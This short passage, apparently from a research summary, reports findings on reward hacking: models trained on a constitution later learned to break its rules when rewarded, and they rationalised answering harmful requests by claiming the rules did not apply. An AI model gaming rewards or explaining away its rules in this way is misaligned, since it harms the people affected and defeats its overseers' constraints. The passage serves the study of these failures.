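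Rewards that favour breaking the rules are a harder test, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it. Khursheed and colleagues found that models trained on a constitution still learned to break its rules when later training rewarded this. When these models answered harmful requests, they usually reasoned that the rules did not apply. Giving them a value-based reason for the rules did not make this reasoning less common.
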